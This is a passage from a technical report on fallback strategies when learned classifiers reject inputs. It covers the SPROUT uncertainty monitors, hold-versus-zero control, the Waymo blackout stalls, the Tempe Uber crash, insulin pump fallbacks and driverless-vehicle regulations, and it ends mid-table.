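The same research group also built a more elaborate safety wrapper called SPROUT, described in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026). SPROUT combines up to nine measures of uncertainty, such as the top class probability, agreement with other classifiers and the input's similarity to the training data. A second classifier, trained on millions of earlier predictions, uses these measures to estimate whether the original classifier's answer is wrong.

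SPROUT performed best with a logistic regression on network data, where it cut errors from 22.63% to zero while rejecting 22.64% of inputs, so it made almost no false rejections. On photographs of food, it reduced one network's errors from 16.69% to 3.28%. It gave little benefit on two other image sets, of flowers and facial expressions. For images, agreement with other networks was by far the most informative measure.

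SPROUT's extra checks made classification about four to five times slower. If a network normally takes 20 milliseconds per image, a fivefold increase adds 80 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.1 metres. This delay applies to every image, including those that SPROUT accepts, and any reprocessing after a rejection adds to it.

### When to stop looking for more information

A system should seek more information only while the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm from delay. Let L₀ be the expected loss from the best action available now, L₁ the expected loss if the system chooses the best action after getting the information, and C the additional expected loss from the delay. The system should seek the information only if L₀ − L₁ > C.

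Suppose a car's classifier rejects an image that has a 20% chance of showing an obstacle. Braking hard when there is no obstacle has a loss of 10, because a car behind may run into it, and hitting an obstacle has a loss of 1,000. Braking now has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, while driving on has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so the best immediate action is to brake.

A second reading that is right 90% of the time would not help here, because the car should brake whatever it shows. Even if the reading showed a clear road, the chance of an obstacle would still be 2.7%, so driving on would have an expected loss of 27, compared with 9.7 for braking. A reading that is right 99% of the time could change the decision and would reduce the expected loss from 8 to about 2.1, a benefit of 5.9. If the delay added 20 units of loss when there was a real obstacle, C would be 0.2 × 20 = 4, which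 is less than the benefit, so the car should take the reading. If it added 50 units, C would be 10, and the car should brake at once.

A system that checks one reading at a time can stop too early, because two readings that are each right 90% of the time have a combined benefit of about 4.5, even though the first alone has none. This figure holds only if their errors are independent, and errors from successive images or similar networks often are not. Two readings also take longer, so C is higher.

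The rule depends on reasonable estimates of how likely each outcome is. After a novelty rejection, the classifier's probabilities are unreliable, and a system that uses them might stop too late or too early. A fixed time limit gives some protection against these mistakes, since reprocessing has to end when the time budget runs out, whatever the estimates.

### Asking a person

A person can supply knowledge that the system lacks, such as what a police officer's gesture means. Operators of driverless cars therefore employ remote assistants, who respond to the cars' requests for information but usually do not steer them. Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its typical one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office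 of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 milliseconds at one company.

The network accounts for only a small part of the wait, because the assistant also has to become free, understand the scene and decide. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres during a 300-millisecond network round trip, but 833 metres during a one-minute review. Asking a person therefore suits a car that has stopped or can keep driving safely without the answer. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if no assistant responds.

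The assistant's answer may also be wrong. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car followed this advice, although the companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

How long a car waits depends mainly on the number of requests compared with the number of operators. Suppose 100 cars each send 10 requests an hour and 5 operators each settle 60 an hour. The operators receive 1,000 requests an hour and settle 300, so the backlog grows by 700 every hour if the cars keep sending requests at the same rate. After one hour, a new request has to wait 2 hours and 20 minutes.

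If each car stops until it gets an answer, the backlog cannot exceed 100, because a waiting car sends no further requests. The operators can answer 300 requests an hour, which is as many as 30 moving cars send. The other 70 cars are stopped at any given time, and the average wait is about 14 minutes per request.

Waits grow sharply even before requests exceed capacity. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals, if one operator settles 60 requests an hour, the average wait is one minute when 30 arrive per hour and nine minutes when 54 arrive. Staffing that looks adequate on an ordinary day may therefore leave little spare capacity for a surge.

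Outsiders cannot easily check how much spare capacity a company has. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their assistants intervene. Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Estimating how long a car would wait also requires the number of requests per car and the time each one takes.

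### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. A car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and then waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars.

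In the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Waymo began returning cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and assistants took longer to respond. Some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park cars or recall them to depots.

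829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more when the car could not proceed without outside help. Not all of these were at dark signals, since the count includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well.

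The remaining stops had serious effects. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

The cars' requests all had the same cause, so they arrived together. A company that plans for the average number of requests, as if each car's difficulties were independent, will have too few assistants on such a day. Each request may have been sensible for the car that sent it, but a car programmed to compare the benefit of an answer only with its own delay doesn't account for the delay it causes for other cars in the queue and for traffic behind it.

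Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could create delays "even greater than what one might expect from insufficient capacity alone". Some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free certain cars first. A queue that handled each car separately would not take this into account.

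Smith also questions whether a car has a proper fallback if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may depend on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car that simply waits in an active lane for assistance would arguably belong in level 3. Stopping for a few seconds at an intersection may be harmless, but there was no guarantee that the cars' wait would be that short.

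After the power cut, Waymo set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also now mark an area as having a blackout and send this information to its cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had introduced a system for ranking operational problems by priority and had given its emergency hotline staff more training. It declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

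The blackout notice reduces the number of requests because the cars can use it to interpret a dark signal. A dark signal might mean a power failure or a camera that cannot see the light, but a power failure is much more likely in an area with a known blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that during a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

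One notice can serve hundreds of cars at once, whereas an assistant has to answer their requests one by one. But with a notice, a person no longer checks those crossings. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car set to treat one of them as a four-way stop must recognize without help that an officer is in charge.

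## When is it safe to hold the current action?

While a system takes another reading or waits for a person, it still needs a command to follow. The simplest choice is to hold the last command that came from an accepted input. Control engineers face the same problem in systems without a learned component. A wireless network may drop a message on its way to a motor, or a busy processor may finish a calculation too late for the motor to use. Engineers usually program the motor either to hold the last command or to set the command to zero when no new one arrives.

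### Holding and zeroing

Whether to hold the last command or set it to zero depends largely on how the process behaves without correction. Suppose a heated tank is x degrees warmer than its surroundings, and one period later it is x′ = 0.9x + u degrees warmer. The tank loses a tenth of its extra heat in each period, and the heater adds u. At x = 10, a command of u = 1 keeps the temperature steady. If the readings then become unusable, holding that command keeps x at 10, while zeroing it lets x fall to 9, 8.1 and about 7.3 over three periods.

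Other processes drift further from their target if nothing corrects them. Suppose the error x becomes x′ = 1.2x + u in the next period, so it grows by 20% per period without correction, and the controller sets the command u = −0.7x. If x starts at 1, the first command is −0.7 and the error falls to 0.5. The monitor then rejects every input.

| Rejections in a row | Error with holding | Error with zeroing |
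|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.82 | 0.72 |
| 3 | −1.68 | 0.86 |
| 4 | −2.72 | 1.04 |

Holding the last command works better than zeroing it for a single rejection, but worse once a second rejection follows. At x = 0.5, a fresh command would be −0.35, so the held command of −0.7 is twice as strong as it should be but still pushes in the right direction. One period later, the error is slightly negative and the command should be slightly positive, so the held command pushes the wrong way and the error grows quickly. A zero command never pushes the wrong way, but it does not stop the drift.

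*To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares the two strategies mathematically and shows that neither is always better, even for processes as simple as this one. In the model, the network loses each command independently with probability q. For each strategy, Schenato found the controller gain (the −0.7 in the example) that minimizes the expected sum of squared errors over time plus a penalty on the squared commands. If the error grows by a factor of a per period without correction, neither strategy can bring it under control unless q is below 1/a², which is 0.69 for a = 1.2.

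If commands carry no penalty, zeroing always has a lower expected cost than holding. Starting from an error of 1, the lowest expected cost is 1/(1 − qa²) for zeroing and (1 − q²a²)/(1 − qa²)² for holding. With a = 1.2 and half of all commands lost, these are 3.6 and 8.2. If the penalty on commands is large enough, holding is better at low loss rates. The best commands are then small and change little between periods, so the last one is still nearly right. Zeroing is better again as the loss rate approaches the limit, because long runs of losses make a held command overshoot.

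The best gain also depends on the strategy. With half of the commands lost and no penalty, the best gain is −1.2 for zeroing and −0.375 for holding. A designer who plans to hold after rejections may therefore need a gentler controller. Adding holding to an existing controller without retuning it could cause large swings.

In *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems*, Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021) tested holding the last command and zeroing it on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm balances upright. The controller normally sends a command every 10 milliseconds, and the researchers made it miss 20 deadlines in a row. They tracked a measure that combines the error with the size of the commands, where higher is worse. Averaged over 500 runs for each version, it peaked at 34 to 44 times its normal value with holding and about 4 times with zeroing. Holding any nonzero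 command for 0.2 seconds pushes the rod further from upright.

Vreman, Cervin and Maggio simulated 133 industrial processes, all stable without correction. Holding the last command led to much faster recovery than zeroing it, whether the controller missed one deadline or 20 in a row. The disturbances changed slowly, so the last command still counteracted them, while zeroing removed that compensation. They conclude that the choice between holding and zeroing should depend on the process and its disturbances.

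A system can also hold a plan instead of a single command. Schenato mentions controllers that send several future commands in one message, so that the actuator can use them if later messages don't arrive. In the example above, the controller could send −0.7, −0.35 and −0.175 at the start. With an exact model and no disturbances, the error would fall to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, even if the monitor rejected every later input. A car that has planned the next few seconds can follow a bend instead of keeping its steering wheel fixed. The plan depends on the last accepted view of the road, so it too becomes outdated.

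### Weakly-hard constraints

Engineers often express the limit on missing commands as a weakly-hard constraint, such as "at most m misses in any K consecutive periods". A hard constraint would allow no misses. The notation varies between papers, and *A Formal Approach towards Safe and Stable Schedule Synthesis* (Banerjee, Duggirala and colleagues, 2025) instead uses m for the minimum number of deadlines that the controller must meet.

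The table above is enough to prove such limits for the example. Each accepted input produces a fresh command, so it is enough to check how the error changes from one accepted input to the next. Because the example started at x = 1, each entry in the table is also the factor that multiplies the error between accepted inputs. With holding, the factor is −0.10 for one rejection, −0.82 for two and −1.68 for three. If at most two rejections occur in a row, every factor is between −1 and 1, so the error shrinks towards zero whatever order the rejections come in. With zeroing, the system can tolerate three in a row, since the factor first exceeds 1 at four.

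The number of accepted inputs between runs of rejections also matters. If the system holds through three rejections, accepts one input, and repeats this pattern, the error grows by 68% every four periods. A limit of three rejections in any five periods rules this pattern out. The worst pattern it allows is three rejections followed by two accepted inputs, which shrinks the error because it multiplies its size by 1.68 × 0.5 = 0.84 every five periods. A counter that stops the system at four rejections in a row, and resets after each accepted input, would allow the unstable pattern.

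Real systems have several quantities that change together, such as position, speed and angle, so matrices replace the single factors. Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, prove stability for such systems in three steps:

1. They draw a graph of every sequence of hits and misses that the constraint allows. Each node represents a recent history, and each arrow leads to a permitted next outcome.
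2. They write one matrix for how the system changes in a period with a new command and another for a period without one. The second matrix depends on whether the actuator holds or zeroes. If late calculations may finish in a later period, they add a third matrix for that case.
3. They calculate bounds on the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate per period that any permitted sequence of these matrices can produce. If it is below 1, the system is stable under every permitted sequence, including those that nobody has tested.

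They applied this method to a typical industrial process whose controller runs every half second. In one version, the system discards late calculations and holds the last command. With at most one missed deadline in any three periods, the growth rate was no higher than 0.971, which proves stability. With at most two misses in any three, the rate was between 0.956 and 1.085, so the method could not determine whether the system was stable. They also proved that a system stable under one constraint remains stable under any stricter one. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used the joint spectral radius for limits on the number of misses in a row.

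A stable system can still be unsafe. With three rejections followed by two accepted inputs, the error in the example shrinks by 16% every five periods, but it first swings from 1 to −1.68. If x were a car's distance in metres from its intended path, with a wall 1.5 metres from the path on the other side, the car would hit the wall on that first swing. Banerjee and colleagues therefore check safety separately, by requiring the system to stay within a set distance of how it would behave without any misses.

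### Applying these limits to rejections

A motor responds to a held command in the same way whether the new command was late or rejected, so the calculations for missed deadlines also apply to holding after a rejection. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a situation close to reprocessing. To catch brief hardware faults, a processor runs a control calculation twice and compares the results. If they differ, it runs the calculation again, and if that makes it miss the deadline, the system holds the last command. In the paper's example, four tasks share a processor, and there is no time for the extra run if the controller must meet every deadline. There is time if the controller can tolerate two misses in any ten periods. In principle, a designer could use the same slack to check a rejected image with a second model.

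The limit is hard to guarantee for a classifier. Engineers can often calculate the maximum number of missed deadlines from the processor's workload, but how many of the next ten images a classifier will reject depends on what is in front of the camera. However, the system can enforce a limit by counting rejections and switching to another fallback action before the count exceeds m. The stability proof then covers only the time before the switch, so designers need separate evidence that the next fallback is safe.

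Rejections often depend on the scene, whereas missed deadlines may not. One patch of fog can cause a long run of rejections, which violates the assumption in Schenato's model that losses are independent. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) gives a stability condition for vehicles that switch randomly between modes, each with its own controller gain. Such a random model is useful for rejections only if its probabilities match the conditions on the road. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) includes both the environment and the vehicle's state in its description of the control loop.

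Rejections can also depend on the system's own position. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) describes a neural network that failed to detect a cone at certain distances, and designs a controller that does not rely on the network at those distances. If a car's classifier rejects images at certain distances from an obstacle, holding speed may carry the car out of that range, but it also brings the car closer to the obstacle. Stopping inside the range is safer at first, but the classifier may then keep rejecting images indefinitely.

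The most important difference between a rejected input and a missed deadline is that a rejection may be evidence against the last command. When a processor misses a deadline, the road has probably changed little in the last tenth of a second. But a classifier might reject an image because an overturned lorry is lying across the lane, while the last command, to maintain speed, was based on an earlier image of a clear road. Holding that command is much safer if a brief reflection caused the rejection, but a system that cannot tell a reflection from a new object should not assume the cause was a reflection.

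### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental driving system made by Uber, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

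| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
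| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever her label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The label "other" resembles a rejection, since it meant that the object was unknown, but the system treated it as an ordinary class. It assumed that these objects would stay still, and it ignored them and drove on unless they were directly in the car's path. The car travelled about 85 metres between the first detection and the moment the system recognized an emergency.

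By then, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 70 km/h. Avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s². In such an emergency, the system began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it withheld braking. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert them when the period began.

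If the hazard remained after one second, Uber's system would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only when this would prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator began to steer only 0.02 seconds before. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

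Action suppression was a recheck of a hazard the system had already detected, not a formal reject option. The system had identified a bicycle in the car's path but delayed acting on it. The car moved much as it would have if the system had held its current action after a rejection. It had already started to slow for a planned right turn, and it lost only about 4 km/h during the one-second delay.

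A rough calculation suggests that removing only the delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 50 km/h. The system could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² per second, so it would have taken more than a second to reach full braking. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. The earlier failure to predict the woman's path made a bigger difference. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system recognized her 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time to avoid her.

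The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in an experimental system that is likely to have false alarms. It mainly objected to combining this delay with the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. The fallback during the delay was the operator, who had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a personal phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

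Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's driving system was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The revised system brakes even when braking can only make a crash less severe. It keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and it can predict that pedestrians will cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression period, but it had reduced its maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h, so the result may not apply at higher speeds.

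Newer designs still include short delays before hard braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) proposes that a car brake hard only if it continues to detect an obstacle for a short time. The delay is meant to limit the effect of attacks on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The paper also proposes slowing the car when its perception becomes unstable. The labels in Tempe kept changing for about four seconds, so a similar rule might have slowed the car well before the emergency.

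### An insulin pump without glucose readings

An insulin pump can hold its current action for longer than a car can, because glucose levels change over minutes instead of fractions of a second. An automated pump adjusts its delivery based on glucose sensor readings. It also has a preset basal rate, the steady background dose the patient needs between meals. If the readings become unusable, a typical design continues automatic delivery for a limited time at most, then returns to a preset rate and alerts the patient.

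Suppose a basal rate of 1 unit an hour keeps a patient's glucose steady, and each extra unit eventually lowers it by 50 mg/dL. The patient's glucose is high, at 220 mg/dL, and the controller has raised the delivery rate to 3 units an hour when the sensor fails. Holding this rate for 30 minutes delivers one extra unit, which would bring glucose down to 170. Holding it for two hours delivers four extra units, which would bring it down to a life-threatening 20. With a working sensor, the controller would have reduced the rate long before then. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, and that insulin keeps working for hours, so the time limit on holding the rate must expire well before the patient's glucose is low.

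Setting delivery to zero is also dangerous if it lasts too long, because after several hours without insulin, a patient with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood. Returning to the basal rate removes the controller's latest correction but keeps the background dose. In this example, the patient's glucose would stay too high for a while, which is much less urgent than a severe low.

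The basal rate is not always the safest choice either. If glucose was falling quickly before the sensor failed, the controller may already have stopped delivery. Returning to 1 unit an hour would then add insulin when the patient needs less, so it would be safer to keep delivery stopped for a short time. The alert matters in both cases because the patient can then do a finger-prick test, which does not depend on the failed sensor.

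### Conditions for holding

Holding the current action is safe only if the situation changes little during the hold. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with 0.8 metres of free space on each side of its lane. On a straight road, it may hold its steering safely for several seconds. If the road begins to curve with a radius of 100 metres, the car will be 0.24 metres off course after half a second and will start to leave its lane after about 0.9 seconds. Unless the system has a reliable map or plan of the road ahead, its designer has to assume that a curve may begin at any moment.

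The held command must also be recent and based on valid information. Its age should count from when the sensor took the reading, not from when the controller issued the command. If an image was 0.3 seconds old when the car acted on it, those 0.3 seconds count towards the limit. If the monitor wrongly accepted the output behind a command, holding that command prolongs the mistake. The system should also stop holding a command early if another sensor's data conflicts with it.

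Designers need to set a hard time limit in advance for holding the current action, and define a next action that starts automatically when the limit expires, as when the pump returns to its basal rate. The limit must fit within the time budget and leave enough time for the next action to work. Uber's system had both a fixed limit and a defined next step, but after the one-second delay in Tempe, an alert and a gradual slowdown had only 0.2 seconds to take effect.

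## What other fallback actions are there, and when do they cause harm?

When the time limit on holding expires, the system has to do something else. It can assume the worst about the rejected input, slow down to get a better view, switch to a simpler controller, retreat, stop, or hand control to a person. Each of these actions is useful in some situations but can cause harm in others.

### Assuming the worst plausible class

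A rejected input usually still provides some information. For example, a classifier may be unable to distinguish a plastic bag on the road from a child, but give every other class almost no probability. The car can then act as if the object were a child. More generally, the system chooses the action a that minimizes the worst-case loss, max L(a, c), over every class c that is still plausible. Conformal prediction sets can supply these classes.

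US railways apply the same rule to signals. If a signal is dark or unclear, the crew must treat it as showing its most restrictive indication. Waymo's cars similarly treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop.

The rule works only if the safe action for the worst class is also tolerable for the others. Braking hard for a plastic bag usually wastes a few seconds, but it may cause a crash if a lorry is close behind. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled its software in 2024 because its cars could brake unexpectedly when the system wrongly responded to a perceived risk ahead. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* says this may increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

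When a classifier rejects an input as novel, the true class may not be among its known classes. If a car's classifier covers only stationary kinds of debris, planning for the worst of them still doesn't account for movement. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US scientific advisory body, therefore recommends a very large safety margin around any novel object that looks capable of moving.

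### Slowing down to get a better view

A train that passes an unreliable signal often continues at "restricted speed". US federal rules define this as a speed that lets the train stop within half the distance the crew can see, and that doesn't exceed 20 miles (32 km) an hour. Two trains approaching each other at restricted speed can therefore both stop before they collide.

The National Academies give a similar example for cars. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer, which may make the object recognizable. At night, it could also turn up its headlights.

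Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and can brake at 7 m/s². If it keeps its speed, it must start braking hard 55 metres from the object, which gives it 1.6 seconds to identify what is there. If it immediately slows at a gentle 2 m/s², it can wait to brake hard until it is 37 metres away, which gives it 2.5 seconds, or about nine more images at ten images a second. The object also covers about twice as many pixels at 37 metres as at 55.

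Slowing down helps only if the view is likely to improve and the traffic behind can slow down too. In thick fog or with a dirty lens, the car may reach the last safe braking point before it has identified the object. It then has to brake hard, so slowing down needs a planned next action, just as holding does.

### Hedged action compared with a hard reject

The National Academies treat the slowing car as one case of a general approach. They want learned components to report calibrated probabilities, and the system to use these to choose actions that hedge against uncertainty or reduce it. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events predicted at 20% happen about 20% of the time. A component that outputs only ∅ discards information the rest of the system could use.

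Suppose again that a shape may be a bag or a child. Driving on has a loss of 1,000 if it is a child and 0 if it is a bag. Slowing gently has losses of 20 and 1, and braking hard has losses of 5 and 10. The expected losses depend on the probability of a child:

| Action | 5% chance of a child | 20% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 50 | 200 | 600 |
| Slow gently | 1.95 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
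| Brake hard | 9.75 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

With a rejection threshold of 0.9, the classifier would answer "bag" when the chance of a child is 5%. A car that relied on this answer would drive on, with an expected loss about 25 times that of slowing gently. The classifier would reject the image at both 20% and 60%, and the car would use the same fallback, although it should slow gently at 20% and brake hard at 60%. A stricter threshold for "bag" would correct the mistake at 5% but would not help the car distinguish between 20% and 60%.

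Hedging can cause harm when the classifier's probabilities are wrong. If the classifier puts the chance of a child at 0.05% when it is really 20%, the car calculates an expected loss of 0.5 for driving on and 1.01 for slowing. It drives on, and the true expected loss is 200. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* that a larger penalty for collisions cannot solve this problem, because a badly calibrated model can still rate an unsafe action as better under any finite penalty.

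Their tests also show that a model can be accurate without being calibrated. They trained one collision predictor with a calibration objective and one without. The two ranked dangerous situations above safe ones almost equally well, but the average gap between predicted and observed collision rates was 4 percentage points with the objective and 14 without it. Like conformal guarantees, calibration can fail when conditions change.

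The National Academies recommend that every learned component have a novelty detector that raises an alarm when the component cannot reliably process an input. They warn that such detectors are never perfect, and that engineers cannot check some of the necessary assumptions before deployment. A sensible design would output the classifier's probabilities for ambiguous inputs, where they are informative, and return ∅ only for novel inputs. After a novelty rejection, the system needs a cautious action that does not depend on those probabilities.

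### Simpler controllers and human operators

A backup controller usually performs worse than the learned one but is easier to verify. Model predictive shielding, a method cited by Zhong and colleagues, switches to a backup whenever it cannot certify that the system could recover from the learned controller's next action. An insulin pump that returns to its basal rate also switches to a simpler controller. The backup must work without the rejected input and take over while it can still keep the system safe.

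The flight computers of Airbus airliners make a similar switch, although they contain no learned component. They normally prevent the pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. If the airspeed readings disagree, the computers reject them and change to a simpler mode without this protection. On Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, ice briefly blocked the speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, the computers changed mode, and the crew took over. The crew raised the nose and did not recognize the resulting stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board.

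The crew were in the cockpit with working controls, but they had to take over suddenly, at night, with unreliable speed readings and less protection than usual. Handovers often happen in difficult situations because that is when automation tends to disconnect. A person can take over safely only if they are paying attention, have information that does not depend on the rejected input, and have enough time to understand it.

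Remote staff face a further difficulty because they see the scene through the vehicle's own sensors and a network. In a letter asking the US road safety regulator to investigate these operations, Markey (2026) reports that companies set different standards for remote staff's qualifications and for network delay.

### Retreating

One fallback is to retreat, as airline crews do when they cannot see the runway. On a common type of instrument approach, the crew must see the runway or its lights by about 60 metres above the ground. Otherwise they climb away, then try again or fly to another airport. This fallback works well because the sky above the runway is normally unobstructed and the aircraft is safer higher up. It requires enough engine power to climb and enough fuel to land later, and each new attempt leaves less fuel.

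A robot on the ground can retrace its path. Zhong and colleagues designed a system that records recent positions and can reverse to the last one where it had an acceptable action. This path was clear a moment ago, but a person may have stepped into it since then. Reversing a movement also cannot undo some actions, such as dropping a glass.

### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it usually stops. SAE J3016, which defines the industry's levels of automation but is not a safety standard, calls the resulting state a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that the 2021 edition defines this as a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk does not have to be the lowest possible, so a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway could meet the definition.

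J3016 also does not prescribe a particular manoeuvre, so the car may stop in its current path, move out of traffic or return to its depot. ISO, the international standards body, publishes the same definitions jointly with SAE. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a 2026 edition of J3016 is on a UN working group's agenda.

A separate standard, ISO 23793-1 (2024), covers two manoeuvres. In a straight stop, the car brakes without following the lane. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane, which requires a usable view or map of the road. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² travels 24 metres before it stops. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a straight stop would leave it 2.9 metres off course, in the next lane or off the road.

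UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars that have a driver, is more specific about the manoeuvre. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must slow down within its lane with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s². Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in that time, so the system must still be able to drive safely after requesting a takeover.

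The limit on braking protects the traffic behind but lengthens the stop. With an obstacle 25 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h must start braking within less than 0.1 seconds to stop in time at 4 m/s², compared with 0.8 seconds at 7 m/s². Regulation 157 therefore has a separate emergency manoeuvre with harder braking for imminent collisions. A system that has rejected its input about the road may be unable to determine which of the two manoeuvres it needs.

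In June 2026, a UN forum adopted UN Regulation 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. It covers cars, buses and lorries. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems do not pose an unreasonable safety risk. GlobalAutoRegs lists an amendment that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one annex. The new term is more accurate because it implies only that the fallback reduces the risk. Related amendments add deceleration limits to the same part of the text. The regulation takes effect only in countries that have joined the underlying agreement and have not opted out, and the United States has not joined.

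### Stopping first

Zhong and colleagues arrange several fallbacks in a fixed order. In their system, a learned model ranks possible actions for a robot, and a "shield" of fixed rules removes any that would be unsafe, such as those that would cause a collision or leave too little room to stop. If the shield removes every action, the robot works through a fallback ladder:

1. **Stop.** The robot carries out a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
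2. **Recover.** It reverses to the last position from which it had an acceptable action.
3. **Replan.** It generates a larger and more varied set of actions over a shorter period, and checks them again.
4. **Escalate.** It asks a person to operate it remotely and saves its observations for later analysis.

The robot is supposed to try these steps in order until one succeeds. The design assumes the robot can always stop, so if success meant only reaching a safe state, it would never go past the first step. The later steps make sense as ways to get a stopped robot moving again.

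The researchers tested the system in simulation on ten household tasks for a robot arm, with 600 attempts for each version:

| Version | Tasks completed | Collisions | Robot stuck | Human interventions | Fallback used |
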